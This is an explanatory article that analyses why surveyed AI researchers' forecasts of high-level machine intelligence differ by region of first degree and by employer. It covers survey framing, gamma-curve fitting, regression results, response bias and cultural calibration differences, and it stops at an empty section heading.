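# Why expert forecasts of transformative AI differ between countries and institutions

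## What is an AI timeline forecast, and why might experts disagree by region or employer?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, expressed as probabilities spread over future years. People usually summarize it as the year when the probability reaches 50%. Researchers have gathered such estimates since 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working close to AI and got a median answer of 50 years. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list maintained by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, included 20 surveys by January 2024. Twelve of them produced a 50% date, with medians ranging from 2035 to 2074.

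Part of that spread follows where the respondents come from. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at the NIPS and ICML machine-learning conferences in 2015. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia put human-level AI 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. The kind of work people do may matter too, though the early evidence is mixed. In polls from 2012 and 2013 listed by AI Impacts, attendees at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or machines with broad human-like competence) gave a median of 2040 and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence gave 2050, but a sample of the hundred most-cited AI authors also gave 2040. It is odd for forecasts to vary with where people took a first degree, and would be equally odd for them to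 vary by employer, because these people work in overlapping fields, can read the same papers, and are forecasting the same future.

### The event in question

Transformative AI is the event with the largest stakes. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It makes a poor survey question because most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019).

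Transformative AI is also hard to date because its invention and its effects may come years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the first capable system, which will probably exist inside the company that built it, from its spread into widely used products and from measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who forecasts 2030 and an economist who forecasts 2045 may therefore both be right, if the first is dating the invention and the second its economic effects.

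Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect forecasts of when AI will first reach a given capability. The standard milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Some respondents are instead asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones sound nearly identical, but their forecasts differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

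Other surveys use similar names for easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose respondents gave 2060 as the date for machines that can do "every or almost every" task humans can do now. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who entered the project's previous forecasting survey, but it defines HLMI as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which doesn't require physical work such as wiring a house.

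A more recent figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They were forecasting an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists (the median was 80%) and then, assuming they would agree, the year. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would therefore put the overall probability of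 agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This 2050 is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2030, because the two forecasts come from different people, concern different AI systems and use different kinds of probability.

### From three answers to a curve

A timeline, strictly, is the whole probability distribution, which no survey can collect in full. In the 2016 and 2023 surveys, each respondent gave three points on that distribution. Half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave probabilities for three set horizons, such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The framing affects the answers, though logically it should not.

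The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Its two parameters are a shape, k, and a scale, θ, which is measured in years. In the 2016 survey, the team chose k and θ by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. The group's curve for each year is the simple average of its members' curves.

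Suppose two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, give answers that almost exactly fit gamma curves of shape 2, with a scale θ of 10 years for Ana and 40 years for Ben. Under these curves, the probability that transformative AI arrives within t years is 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Ben | 21 | 67 | 156 |
| Group curve | 8 | 31 | 120 |

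At 31 years, Ana's curve is at about 82% and Ben's is at about 18%, so their average is 50%. That makes 31 years the median of the averaged curve, though it is neither Ana's median nor Ben's. It is also well below 42 years, the midpoint of their medians, because Ana's high probability at 31 years offsets Ben's low one.

Two regions can have different forecasts because they have different proportions of the same kinds of people. Suppose one region has two Anas for every Ben and another has two Bens for every Ana. The first region's curve reaches 50% after about 24 years and the second's after about 43, a gap of nearly two decades. You can't tell from figures such as 30 and 74 years alone whether nearly everyone in one group gives early forecasts or a larger minority gives very early ones.

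The gamma curve also cannot represent an answer of "never", because it always rises to 100% eventually. When people wrote "never" or "infinity" in 2023, the analysts entered 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

### Candidate explanations

Experts often disagree for reasons unrelated to region or employer. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces much of the dispute to contrasting beliefs about history and how technologies change societies, which technical knowledge cannot settle. To explain a gap between groups, however, a cause must differ systematically between them, as five candidates could.

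Experts may disagree because one group has better information. Staff at a leading AI company, for example, see models months before release and also see the experiments that fail. Better information should improve a forecaster's discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that do not. Suppose ten milestones might be reached within a year and five of them are. An informed forecaster might have given 70% to those five and 30% to the rest. Someone who gave 70% to all ten expects more progress but has shown no sign of knowing more. The informed group could also have later timelines, since inside knowledge can reveal obstacles. If information explains the disagreement, the gap should narrow once both groups see the same evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine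 intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so an early date was not a sign of better information on those questions.

Position is the effect of where someone works on their forecast, through incentives, colleagues, and who joins or stays. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect this effect among people who work directly on AGI. Those who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, raised the same worry about the earlier polls, in which 72 of 170 respondents came from an AGI conference. If position affects forecasts, they should vary by employer without any matching gain in accuracy. Incentives and colleagues should change a person's forecast after they move, whereas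 selection means they held the early forecast before they took the job. Position explains the regional gap less naturally, because the 2016 survey grouped people by undergraduate institution, and many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere. Grace and colleagues' regression on those answers did not include current workplace, so it cannot show whether the people who moved had come to resemble their new colleagues.

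The effects of an expert's position and information are hard to separate, because a job supplies both. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people about how much AI tools increase the value of their work (METR, 2026). Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had past findings in mind, including its early-2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. If METR is right, this difference between employers came from a difference in information, which made METR's staff more cautious.

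Optimism about AI can mean expecting either faster progress or better results than the evidence supports. A person can have one without the other; plenty of people expect HLMI soon and dread it. Only the first kind directly changes forecast dates, and it should shift them all in the same way, whether the milestone is easy or hard and whether or not the event happens. For example, Ben's curve is Ana's stretched by a factor of four. If they differed this way on every question, they would still rank the milestones in the same order. Optimism about speed therefore can't fully explain why a group is early on some milestones and late on others.

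Some countries may have stronger AI models, more computing power or more talent, but this should affect forecasts of AI capabilities only indirectly, because a capability milestone has one date for the whole world. The HLMI question does not specify a country, and for the narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs anywhere could do it within a year. If a lab in California reaches a milestone, it has arrived for a respondent in Beijing as well. Local progress can then affect a forecast in only two ways. Respondents may extrapolate from the progress around them, an effect that should fade as everyone gets to see the same systems. Or they may answer for their own country, in which case adding "anywhere in the world" to the question should shrink the regional gap. Deployment and economic transformation are different because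 they can come to one country well before another.

Finally, the groups may be answering different questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts could arise because some people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines. If such readings vary with language, schooling or workplace, groups that agree about the technology would still give different forecasts. The gap should be wide for broad milestones and small for concrete ones like folding laundry, and tighter definitions should reduce it. However, a distant milestone also leaves more room for any disagreement. Ana and Ben would be decades apart on HLMI and perhaps a few years apart on laundry without misreading anything, so proportional gaps are a fairer measure than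 gaps in years.

Anyone acting on these forecasts needs to know why they differ. Suppose a minister has one memo from an AI company's staff that gives 2030 and another from university researchers that gives 2050. If the company's staff have better information, their date deserves more weight. If they lean early for reasons unrelated to evidence, the minister should correct for that before using their date; *Partial Information Framework* (2015) likewise recommends removing bias from forecasts before combining them. Splitting the difference at 2040 is safe only if the disagreement is mostly random error. As *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) explains, taking the mean is good at reducing noise but does not necessarily reduce bias, so the average of five hundred forecasts that all lean early will also be early. If the two memos define the milestone differently, they may not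 conflict, and the minister should ask both groups the same question. HLMI can arrive only once, so any record of the forecasters' accuracy has to come from smaller milestones whose dates have already passed.

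## How large is the regional gap, and has it lasted?

Four surveys of authors at leading machine-learning conferences have compared forecasts by region. In all four, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America. The size of the gap is much less certain. The best-known figures, 44 years in 2016 and 11 years in 2023, cover different groups of people, and most of the apparent three-quarters drop disappears when comparable groups are used.

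| Survey | Venues | Replies | HLMI forecasts | Regional result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 259 | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | 289 | Asia about 38% shorter than North America |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 461 | Asia sooner than North America, size not given |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 1,714 | Asia 11 years sooner than all other regions combined |

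### A threefold difference in 2016

The largest estimate of the gap is also the oldest, and comes from answers that Grace and colleagues collected in May and June 2016 using the strict definition of HLMI. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were even further apart than their regions. The combined Chinese forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 28 years, and the American one after 76. The regional gap therefore can't be the result of how smaller countries were assigned to regions.

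The grouping uses undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin. A graduate of a Beijing university who has worked in California for ten years counts as Asian, so the result may not apply to a comparison of laboratories in China and the United States. *Forecasting AI Progress* also cites an estimate that this method misclassifies the origin of up to 20% of people. Random errors of this kind make the groups look more alike, so if origin is what matters, the true gap is probably somewhat larger than the measured one.

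Regional averages could also mislead if Asian respondents happened to differ in some other way, for instance by being more junior. Grace and colleagues checked this with a regression. For each person, they took the number of years until that person's own probability of HLMI reached 50%, and fitted the natural logarithm of that number to a sum of terms:

ln(years) = constant + region + question framing + gender + citations + seniority

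Asia is the baseline, so its region term is zero. North America's term is 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21. Adding 1.05 to a logarithm multiplies the original number by e^1.05, or about 2.9. If a researcher with an Asian degree forecasts 20 years, the model's estimate for an otherwise similar researcher with a North American degree is about 57 years.

Logarithms compare timelines proportionally, which keeps a few answers in centuries from dominating the result. Grace and colleagues also used a robust regression, which gives less weight to answers far from the general pattern. Each interval in the table below is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted to a ratio.

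| Region of first degree | Coefficient (standard error) | Timeline relative to Asia | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0 (baseline) | 1 | |
| Europe | 0.52 (0.22) | 1.7 times | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| North America | 1.05 (0.21) | 2.9 times | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Middle East | −0.23 (0.37) | 0.8 times | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.27 (0.58) | 0.8 times | 0.2 to 2.4 |

European timelines were about 1.7 times as long as Asian ones, and North American timelines were about 1.7 times as long as European ones. Estimates for the Middle East and the remaining regions are slightly shorter than Asia's, but they are based on few people and have wide intervals. The 2016 result fits equally well with Asian researchers expecting HLMI early and with North American researchers expecting it late.

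Where people had studied predicted their timelines much better than their citation count or years in the field, neither of which had a detectable effect. The coefficients for citations (−0.10) and years in the field (0.10) were both smaller than their standard errors of 0.13.

### Weaker evidence from 2019 and 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress* provides the first check on this result with a new sample, researchers who published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Of the 524 people who replied, 296 gave usable forecasts, 289 of them for HLMI. The target they forecast was easier than the 2016 target. It required machines that could collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey team took those tasks from O*NET, a widely used database of what existing occupations involve.

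The team again regressed the logarithm of each person's timeline, this time with North America as the baseline. In a model containing only demographic variables, the coefficient for Asia was −0.472, with a standard error of 0.229. This means timelines were 38% shorter than in the North American group, with a 95% interval of 2% to 60%. The model's estimate is 67 years for its baseline respondent, a man with a North American degree, and 42 years for an otherwise similar man with an Asian degree. Europe again fell in between, at −0.207, but the standard error of 0.273 is too large to distinguish Europeans from North Americans.

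The paper's description of these results does not match its regression table. According to the text, Asian-educated researchers gave timelines 49% shorter, and in a fuller model, which adds question framing, citations, workplace and several other variables, only the framing was significant. The 49% appears to be the fuller model's coefficient for Asia, −0.495, read directly as a percentage. That reading is accurate only for coefficients close to zero. Since e^−0.495 is 0.61, the timelines were actually 39% shorter. The table also marks this coefficient (standard error 0.230) as significant at the 5% level. The regional gap therefore remained, and if anything grew slightly, when these variables were added to the model.

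A better reason for caution about the 2019 result is that none of the paper's significant coefficients would remain significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many predictors at once. The survey team asks anyone citing the results to mention this. The correction is arguably too harsh on the Asian coefficient, because the 2016 survey had already identified that difference and its expected direction, so the 2019 test checked one advance prediction rather than searching a dozen variables for anything that stood out. But even without the correction, the 2019 estimate is compatible with almost no gap.

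In 2019, North American timelines were about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones, down from 2.9 times in 2016. The new definition may explain the drop, since a target tied to a list of tasks and a 90% threshold leaves less room for different readings. The drop may also be noise. If the true ratio had stayed the same, two surveys of this precision would still differ by this much about 6% of the time, and a constant ratio of two would fit both results.

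Following the same people over time would give a clearer answer. The 2019 team recontacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents, and 84 replied. Only 14% of those who replied, about a dozen people, had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. A dozen people is too few to show whether Asian and North American forecasts had moved closer together.

The 2022 survey should have given clearer evidence of whether the gap lasted. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions and went to authors at the same two conferences. AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with either survey, because the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The overall forecast also moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Comparing Asia with North America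 in 2022 would therefore show whether the regions had converged, with hardly any of the complications that affect the other years.

In their 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues report that researchers with Asian first degrees expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with North American ones in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but they don't give the size of the 2022 gap. They have made anonymised data available, so someone could calculate it if the files record where respondents studied.

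### From 44 years to 11

The 2023 survey has by far the largest regional samples. It includes usable HLMI forecasts from 624 people with first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other groups combined. As in 2016, citations and time in the field made no significant difference, but each of those comparisons covered only a little over 200 people.

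The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are between different groups, so the drop does not show that the regions now largely agree. The 2016 gap is between Asia and North America alone, while the 2023 gap is between Asia and a group that was about half European and only 42% North American. European timelines fell between those of Asia and North America in both 2016 and 2019. If they did so again in 2023, the gap between Asia and North America was more than 11 years.

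A rough calculation shows how much changing the comparison group affects the gap. In 2016 the averaged curve for all respondents reached 50% after 45 years. About a third of the respondents whose region is known had Asian degrees, and their curve reached 50% after 30 years. If the overall figure is roughly the weighted average of the Asian figure and everyone else's, then the figure for everyone else was about 52 years, because (45 − 30/3) ÷ (2/3) is 52.5. Comparing Asian respondents with everyone else, as in 2023, therefore gives a 2016 gap of about 22 years, half the well-known 44.

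The same arithmetic works for 2023, when the overall figure was 24 years, the Asian share was 39% and the gap was 11 years.

| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 45 | 24 |
| First degree in Asia | 30 | about 17 |
| First degree elsewhere | about 52 | about 28 |
| Gap | about 22 | 11 |
| Ratio | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

That leaves a fall in the regional gap from about 22 years to 11, and the general shortening of timelines can account for nearly all of it. The overall forecast went from 45 years to 24. If every respondent in 2016 had cut their timeline by the same proportion, the regional gap would have dropped to about 12 years but stayed the same relative to the overall forecast.

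These estimates are approximate because the median of an averaged curve is not exactly the average of the group medians, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. Weighting the 2016 regression coefficients by each region's share of respondents gives about 57 years for everyone outside Asia, instead of 52. The ratio would then have fallen from about 1.9 in 2016 to 1.6 in 2023. That would be some convergence, but it is well within the margin of error of the 2016 regression, which drew on at most 259 forecasts and is less precise than the 2023 survey.

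The sample also changed in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went only to NeurIPS and ICML authors, and the 2023 survey added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This probably matters less than the other changes. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues differed by only about three months in their dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. But that comparison pools all regions. The new venues could still have narrowed the regional gap by adding Asian researchers with later timelines and North American ones with earlier timelines, while leaving the overall date almost unchanged.

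The journal article, published in October 2025, repeats the 11-year figure, which is based on answers from October 2023. In the fourteen months before that, the overall forecast for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier, which is more than the regional gap. A gap measured in years goes out of date quickly when forecasts move that fast, so the ratio is a safer working assumption today than the 11-year figure, though it also needs to be measured again.

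## How much of the gap does the survey itself produce?

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two framings of the question about HLMI. Those who saw the fixed-probabilities framing gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who saw the fixed-years framing gave it a 50% chance within 34. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same views, so the wording alone doubled the forecast wait. The regional gap in the same survey was smaller, a factor of about 1.6.

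Three of the surveys allow a comparison of the two effects. The 2016 and 2019 ratios below come from regressions on individual forecasts, and the 2023 ratios from group forecasts.

| Survey | Fixed-years timelines relative to fixed-probabilities | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.4 times | North America 2.9 times Asia |
| 2019 | 1.8 times | North America 1.6 times Asia |
| 2023 | 2.0 times | All other regions about 1.6 times Asia |

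*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter in 2019. Like the paper's figure for Asia, this is a raw regression coefficient (−0.570) misread as a percentage. Converted correctly, the effect is 43% shorter timelines, still slightly more than the effect of an Asian first degree in the same model.

The framing effect shows how easily these dates shift, but it can't by itself create a regional gap, because people from every region had the same chance of seeing each version. Even a very unlikely imbalance would have had little effect. If 60% of the Asian group in 2016 had seen the fixed-probabilities version, compared with only 40% of the North American group, that would have added about 0.07 to a regional difference of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale. The 2016 regression also adjusted for framing.

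Framing could contribute to the gap only if it affected one region more than another, and there is reason to suspect it does. The fixed-years questions about HLMI in 2016 stopped at 40 years, but the North American forecast was 74 years. For many North Americans who got those questions, the 50% date is therefore an extrapolation along the fitted gamma curve. On a curve of shape 2, like Ana's and Ben's, someone who gives HLMI a 25% chance within 40 years gets a 50% date of about 70 years, while someone who gives it 20% gets about 81. The same five-point difference matters much less for people who expect HLMI early, since 75% and 80% within 40 years give dates of about 25 and 22 years. A slight tendency to give low percentages could thus add a decade to the forecast of a group that already expects HLMI late.

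People who saw the fixed-probabilities version named their 50% year directly, so their answers depend much less on extrapolation. If the regional gap were much larger among people who saw the fixed-years version, the curve-fitting would be partly responsible for it. None of the survey reports gives the gap separately for each framing, although the 2023 sample is large enough for the comparison.

### Tasks and occupations

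Asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than full automation of labor (FAOL) changes the forecast even more than the framing does. The difference was 69 years in 2023 and 77 in 2016.

Grace and colleagues also point to two features of the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents also had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. (The most common answers, 91 of them, were computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own.) Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, respondents may well give a later date for all jobs. A future survey could test this by asking half its respondents about FAOL first.

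The regional gap appears with both wordings. In 2016 the North American forecast was 2.5 times as long as the Asian one for HLMI and 1.6 times as long for FAOL. How people read the HLMI definition therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it might explain why the gap is wider for HLMI.

### Five gaps instead of one

The 2016 questions about particular jobs offer a further check. Grace and colleagues broke down the answers by the region where respondents earned their first degree. The figures are years until a 50% chance of automation.

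| | North America | Europe | Asia | North America minus Asia | North America relative to Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 times |
| Retail salesperson | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 times |
| Surgeon | 41.0 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 9.6 | 1.3 times |
| AI researcher | 123.6 | 80.0 | 109.0 | 14.6 | 1.1 times |
| Full automation | 168.6 | 130.8 | 104.2 | 64.4 | 1.6 times |

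The ratios in the last column vary, whereas they would be constant if researchers with Asian degrees expected everything sooner by the same proportion. At the HLMI ratio of 2.5, the Asian group's forecast of 10 years for truck driving would correspond to a North American forecast of about 25 years, but the North American group gave 10.6. This is hard to reconcile with a general optimism about speed strong enough to produce the HLMI gap.

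The table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the groups agree about AI and only interpret vague milestones differently. Selling things in a shop is about as concrete as driving a truck, yet it has the largest proportional gap. The order of the regions also changes with the occupation. Europeans gave later dates than North Americans for truck drivers and surgeons, but the earliest date of any region for AI researchers.

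However, much of this unevenness could be noise. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, and if the same people estimated dates for the individual jobs, the regional figures come from roughly 30 Asian and 25 North American respondents. The Asian figures also put full automation five years before the automation of AI researchers, which is contradictory because full automation includes AI research. Averaging can't cause this reversal, because if every respondent's curve had put AI research first, the averaged curves would have too. Some of the answers must have been inconsistent, or the respondents differed between questions, or the fitted curves distorted the answers.

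If individual forecasts for jobs varied as much as those for HLMI, each ratio in the table would be uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and a constant ratio of around 1.4 would fit all five rows. The table is therefore evidence against a uniform effect as large as the HLMI gap, but a smaller effect could apply to every item, with something else widening the gap on HLMI.

A better test is whether the same people predict early dates for every milestone. The 2019 team checked this across their whole sample by regressing each person's dates for three smaller milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, on that person's date for HLMI. They found no correlation (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). Inconsistent answers would hide a weak correlation, and the milestones were mostly near-term, but a strong general tendency to expect AI sooner should still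 have been visible.

### Who is in each group

Most respondents labelled "Asian" in the 2019 survey worked outside Asia. Of all respondents, 39% had a first degree from the region, but only 12% worked there and 9% had taken a PhD there. Even if everyone working in Asia also had a first degree from there, at least about seven in ten of the Asian-educated respondents worked elsewhere. Many people on either side of the regional gap therefore work in the same countries, and some presumably work in the same departments.

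It is not clear which way this grouping distorts the result. If people take on the views of those around them, migration has made the two groups' views more alike, and comparing respondents by where they work would show a wider gap. If early schooling matters more, that comparison would show a narrower gap. The 2019 team collected each respondent's region of work but did not include it in their regressions, so they can't separate the two effects. Doing so properly would require a study that follows people who move.

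Differences in who replies are a smaller worry, as far as anyone can check. Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents to the 2016 survey with a random 399 non-respondents. People with Asian degrees made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, and people with North American degrees made up 25.4% and 22.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 2019, people with Asian degrees made up 39% of respondents and 43% of non-respondents. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If that rate applied to everyone with an Asian first degree, correcting for it would move the overall forecast earlier by less than a year.

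Even if similar shares of researchers reply in each region, the gap could be distorted if different kinds of researchers reply. For example, Asian researchers who expect early dates might be keener to answer than those who expect late ones, while North Americans show no such pattern. The 2016 survey found the widest gap even though its invitation did not mention the topic, which gave people little opportunity to select themselves in this way.

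People can also drop out after opening a survey. The 2019 team excluded 214 of their 524 respondents, about 40%, for not answering the forecasting questions. If people who expected early dates and people who expected late dates dropped out at different rates in different regions, the measured 2019 gap would be wrong, and comparing respondents with non-respondents would not reveal the error. The 2023 survey is much less vulnerable to this problem, because on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

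Selective replies can move a forecast. When the team recontacted the 2016 respondents in 2019, relatively few people with Asian degrees replied. The 49 people whose answers the team could match had originally given a combined HLMI date of 2062, against 2058 for the full 2016 sample. Losing early forecasters would make the date later, but a group of 49 could easily differ by four years through chance. The link between an Asian degree and not replying was also no longer significant once the team controlled for country of study, citations and other characteristics.

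### Do people put beliefs into numbers differently?

Two people can be equally sure of something and still write down different percentages. If the way people turn confidence into numbers varies with education or culture, a survey could find a regional gap even if beliefs don't differ.

Psychologists have looked for such differences for decades. In the 1960s, Lawrence Phillips noticed that Asian students in the United States gave distinctive probability judgements. He and George Wright later found that people from several southeast Asian groups overstated their certainty more than British people did, whether they answered in English or in their own language. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989), Yates, Zhu and colleagues compared China, Japan and the United States. They gave 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan the same 29 questions,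 such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. Each person chose an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. Another 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan answered a similar set.

| Median for each group | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (average stated probability minus share correct) | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
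| Discrimination (average probability when right minus average when wrong) | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

The Chinese group was markedly more overconfident than the American group. It gave nearly half of its answers with 100% certainty, and about 83% of those were correct. But its probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Americans' did. These two differences roughly cancelled out, so the groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly. Treating the Chinese numbers as the American ones plus an error would therefore discard information.

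Another experiment by Yates and colleagues is closer to forecasting an AI timeline. They asked 60 students at Peking University and 54 at Michigan about 20 quantities, half of which were future quantities, such as the temperature in a named city a few days later. For each quantity, the students gave the values they thought it had a 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% chance of falling below. Forecasters give the same kind of answer under the fixed-probabilities framing, but in years. For well-calibrated forecasts, the true value should fall outside the range from 1% to 99% about 2% of the time. For future quantities, it fell outside that range 53.2% of the time for the Chinese students and 41.4% for the Americans.

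Both groups gave ranges that were far too narrow, and the Chinese ranges were somewhat worse. A researcher who is too sure of a date will put the 10% and 90% years too close together, but this does not determine whether the 50% year is 2040 or 2090. In the fixed-years framing, too much certainty pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%, which exaggerates whichever way a person already leans. Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) draw a similar distinction in *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, finding more excess certainty in collectivistic cultures than in individualistic ones, but no systematic difference in how far people overrated their own performance, either in absolute terms or relative to others.

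So the best-documented cultural difference would not make one group's dates decades earlier than another's. It also may not apply to AI researchers, because they work with probabilities every day, and Yates and colleagues asked whether their results would hold for experts making judgments in their own field.

If such a habit explains the gap, schooling is a plausible source. *过度自信的跨文化差异* ("Cross-cultural differences in overconfidence"), a 2018 Chinese review, attributes the difference in certainty to education. According to the review, American schools train students to look for evidence against their own views, while Chinese schools put more weight on memory and on inheriting a tradition. Graduates could keep a habit learned at school after moving to California, which would fit a gap that tracks where researchers took their first degree. But the Japanese students in the 1989 study resembled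 the Americans more than they resembled the Chinese, so testing this idea requires separating Asian countries rather than grouping them as "Asia". If the idea is right, researchers educated in Japan should answer like those educated in the United States.

An analyst could also test for excess certainty directly by comparing how steeply the respondents' fitted curves rise in each region. If the Asian-educated group's curves are no steeper than the others', this explanation becomes much less plausible. None of the survey reports includes that comparison.

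### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out a method for surveys in which groups may use the same scale differently. One of their examples was a question about how much say people have in their government. Chinese respondents rated their own say more highly than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office and Chinese citizens could not do so. The answer "some say" evidently meant different things in the two countries.

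King and colleagues therefore asked everyone to rate invented people described in short stories, or vignettes. One character might have organised neighbours to get clean water, while another suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same stories, so if Chinese respondents rate these characters more generously than Mexican respondents do, the difference must lie in how they use the scale. The analyst then ranks each person's self-rating among their own ratings of the characters. Measured this way, the Chinese respondents had less say than the Mexicans.

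The method works only if people apply the same standard to the characters as to themselves and all understand the stories in the same way.

None of the four surveys of AI researchers used vignettes. In a survey on timelines, they could test how respondents define the milestone. Respondents could say whether HLMI has arrived if machines do all office work better and more cheaply than people but can't repair a boiler, or if a machine could replace every surgeon but no hospital has bought one. Grace and colleagues suspect that physical work and adoption confuse people. If far more researchers from one region than another answered yes to the office-work case, the two groups would be forecasting dates for different events.

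Another set could test how people turn evidence into dates. Everyone would read the same record of an invented technology, including how long twenty comparable projects took, and say how many years the next project needs for a 50% chance of success. Suppose half of the twenty projects finished within 20 years, but Ana says 12 years and Ben says 25. Ana's answer is 12/20 of the historical figure, and Ben's is 25/20. Dividing their HLMI forecasts by these factors moves Ana's from 17 years to 28 and Ben's from 67 to 54. Ben's forecast was almost four times Ana's and is now less than twice hers. The remaining gap is closer to a real disagreement about AI.

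The correction can remove too much. Ana may say 12 years because she is hopeful about technology in general, and dividing by her factor would then remove some of that optimism along with her habits of expression. Stating the record of past projects in full reduces this problem because it leaves her less room for hope. Some vignettes could also describe slow natural processes, which nobody has reason to be hopeful about. If the regional gap shrank equally with both kinds of vignette, the cause would more likely be the way people use numbers. If it shrank more with the technology vignettes, that would suggest optimism about technology.

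## How can information, position and optimism be told apart?

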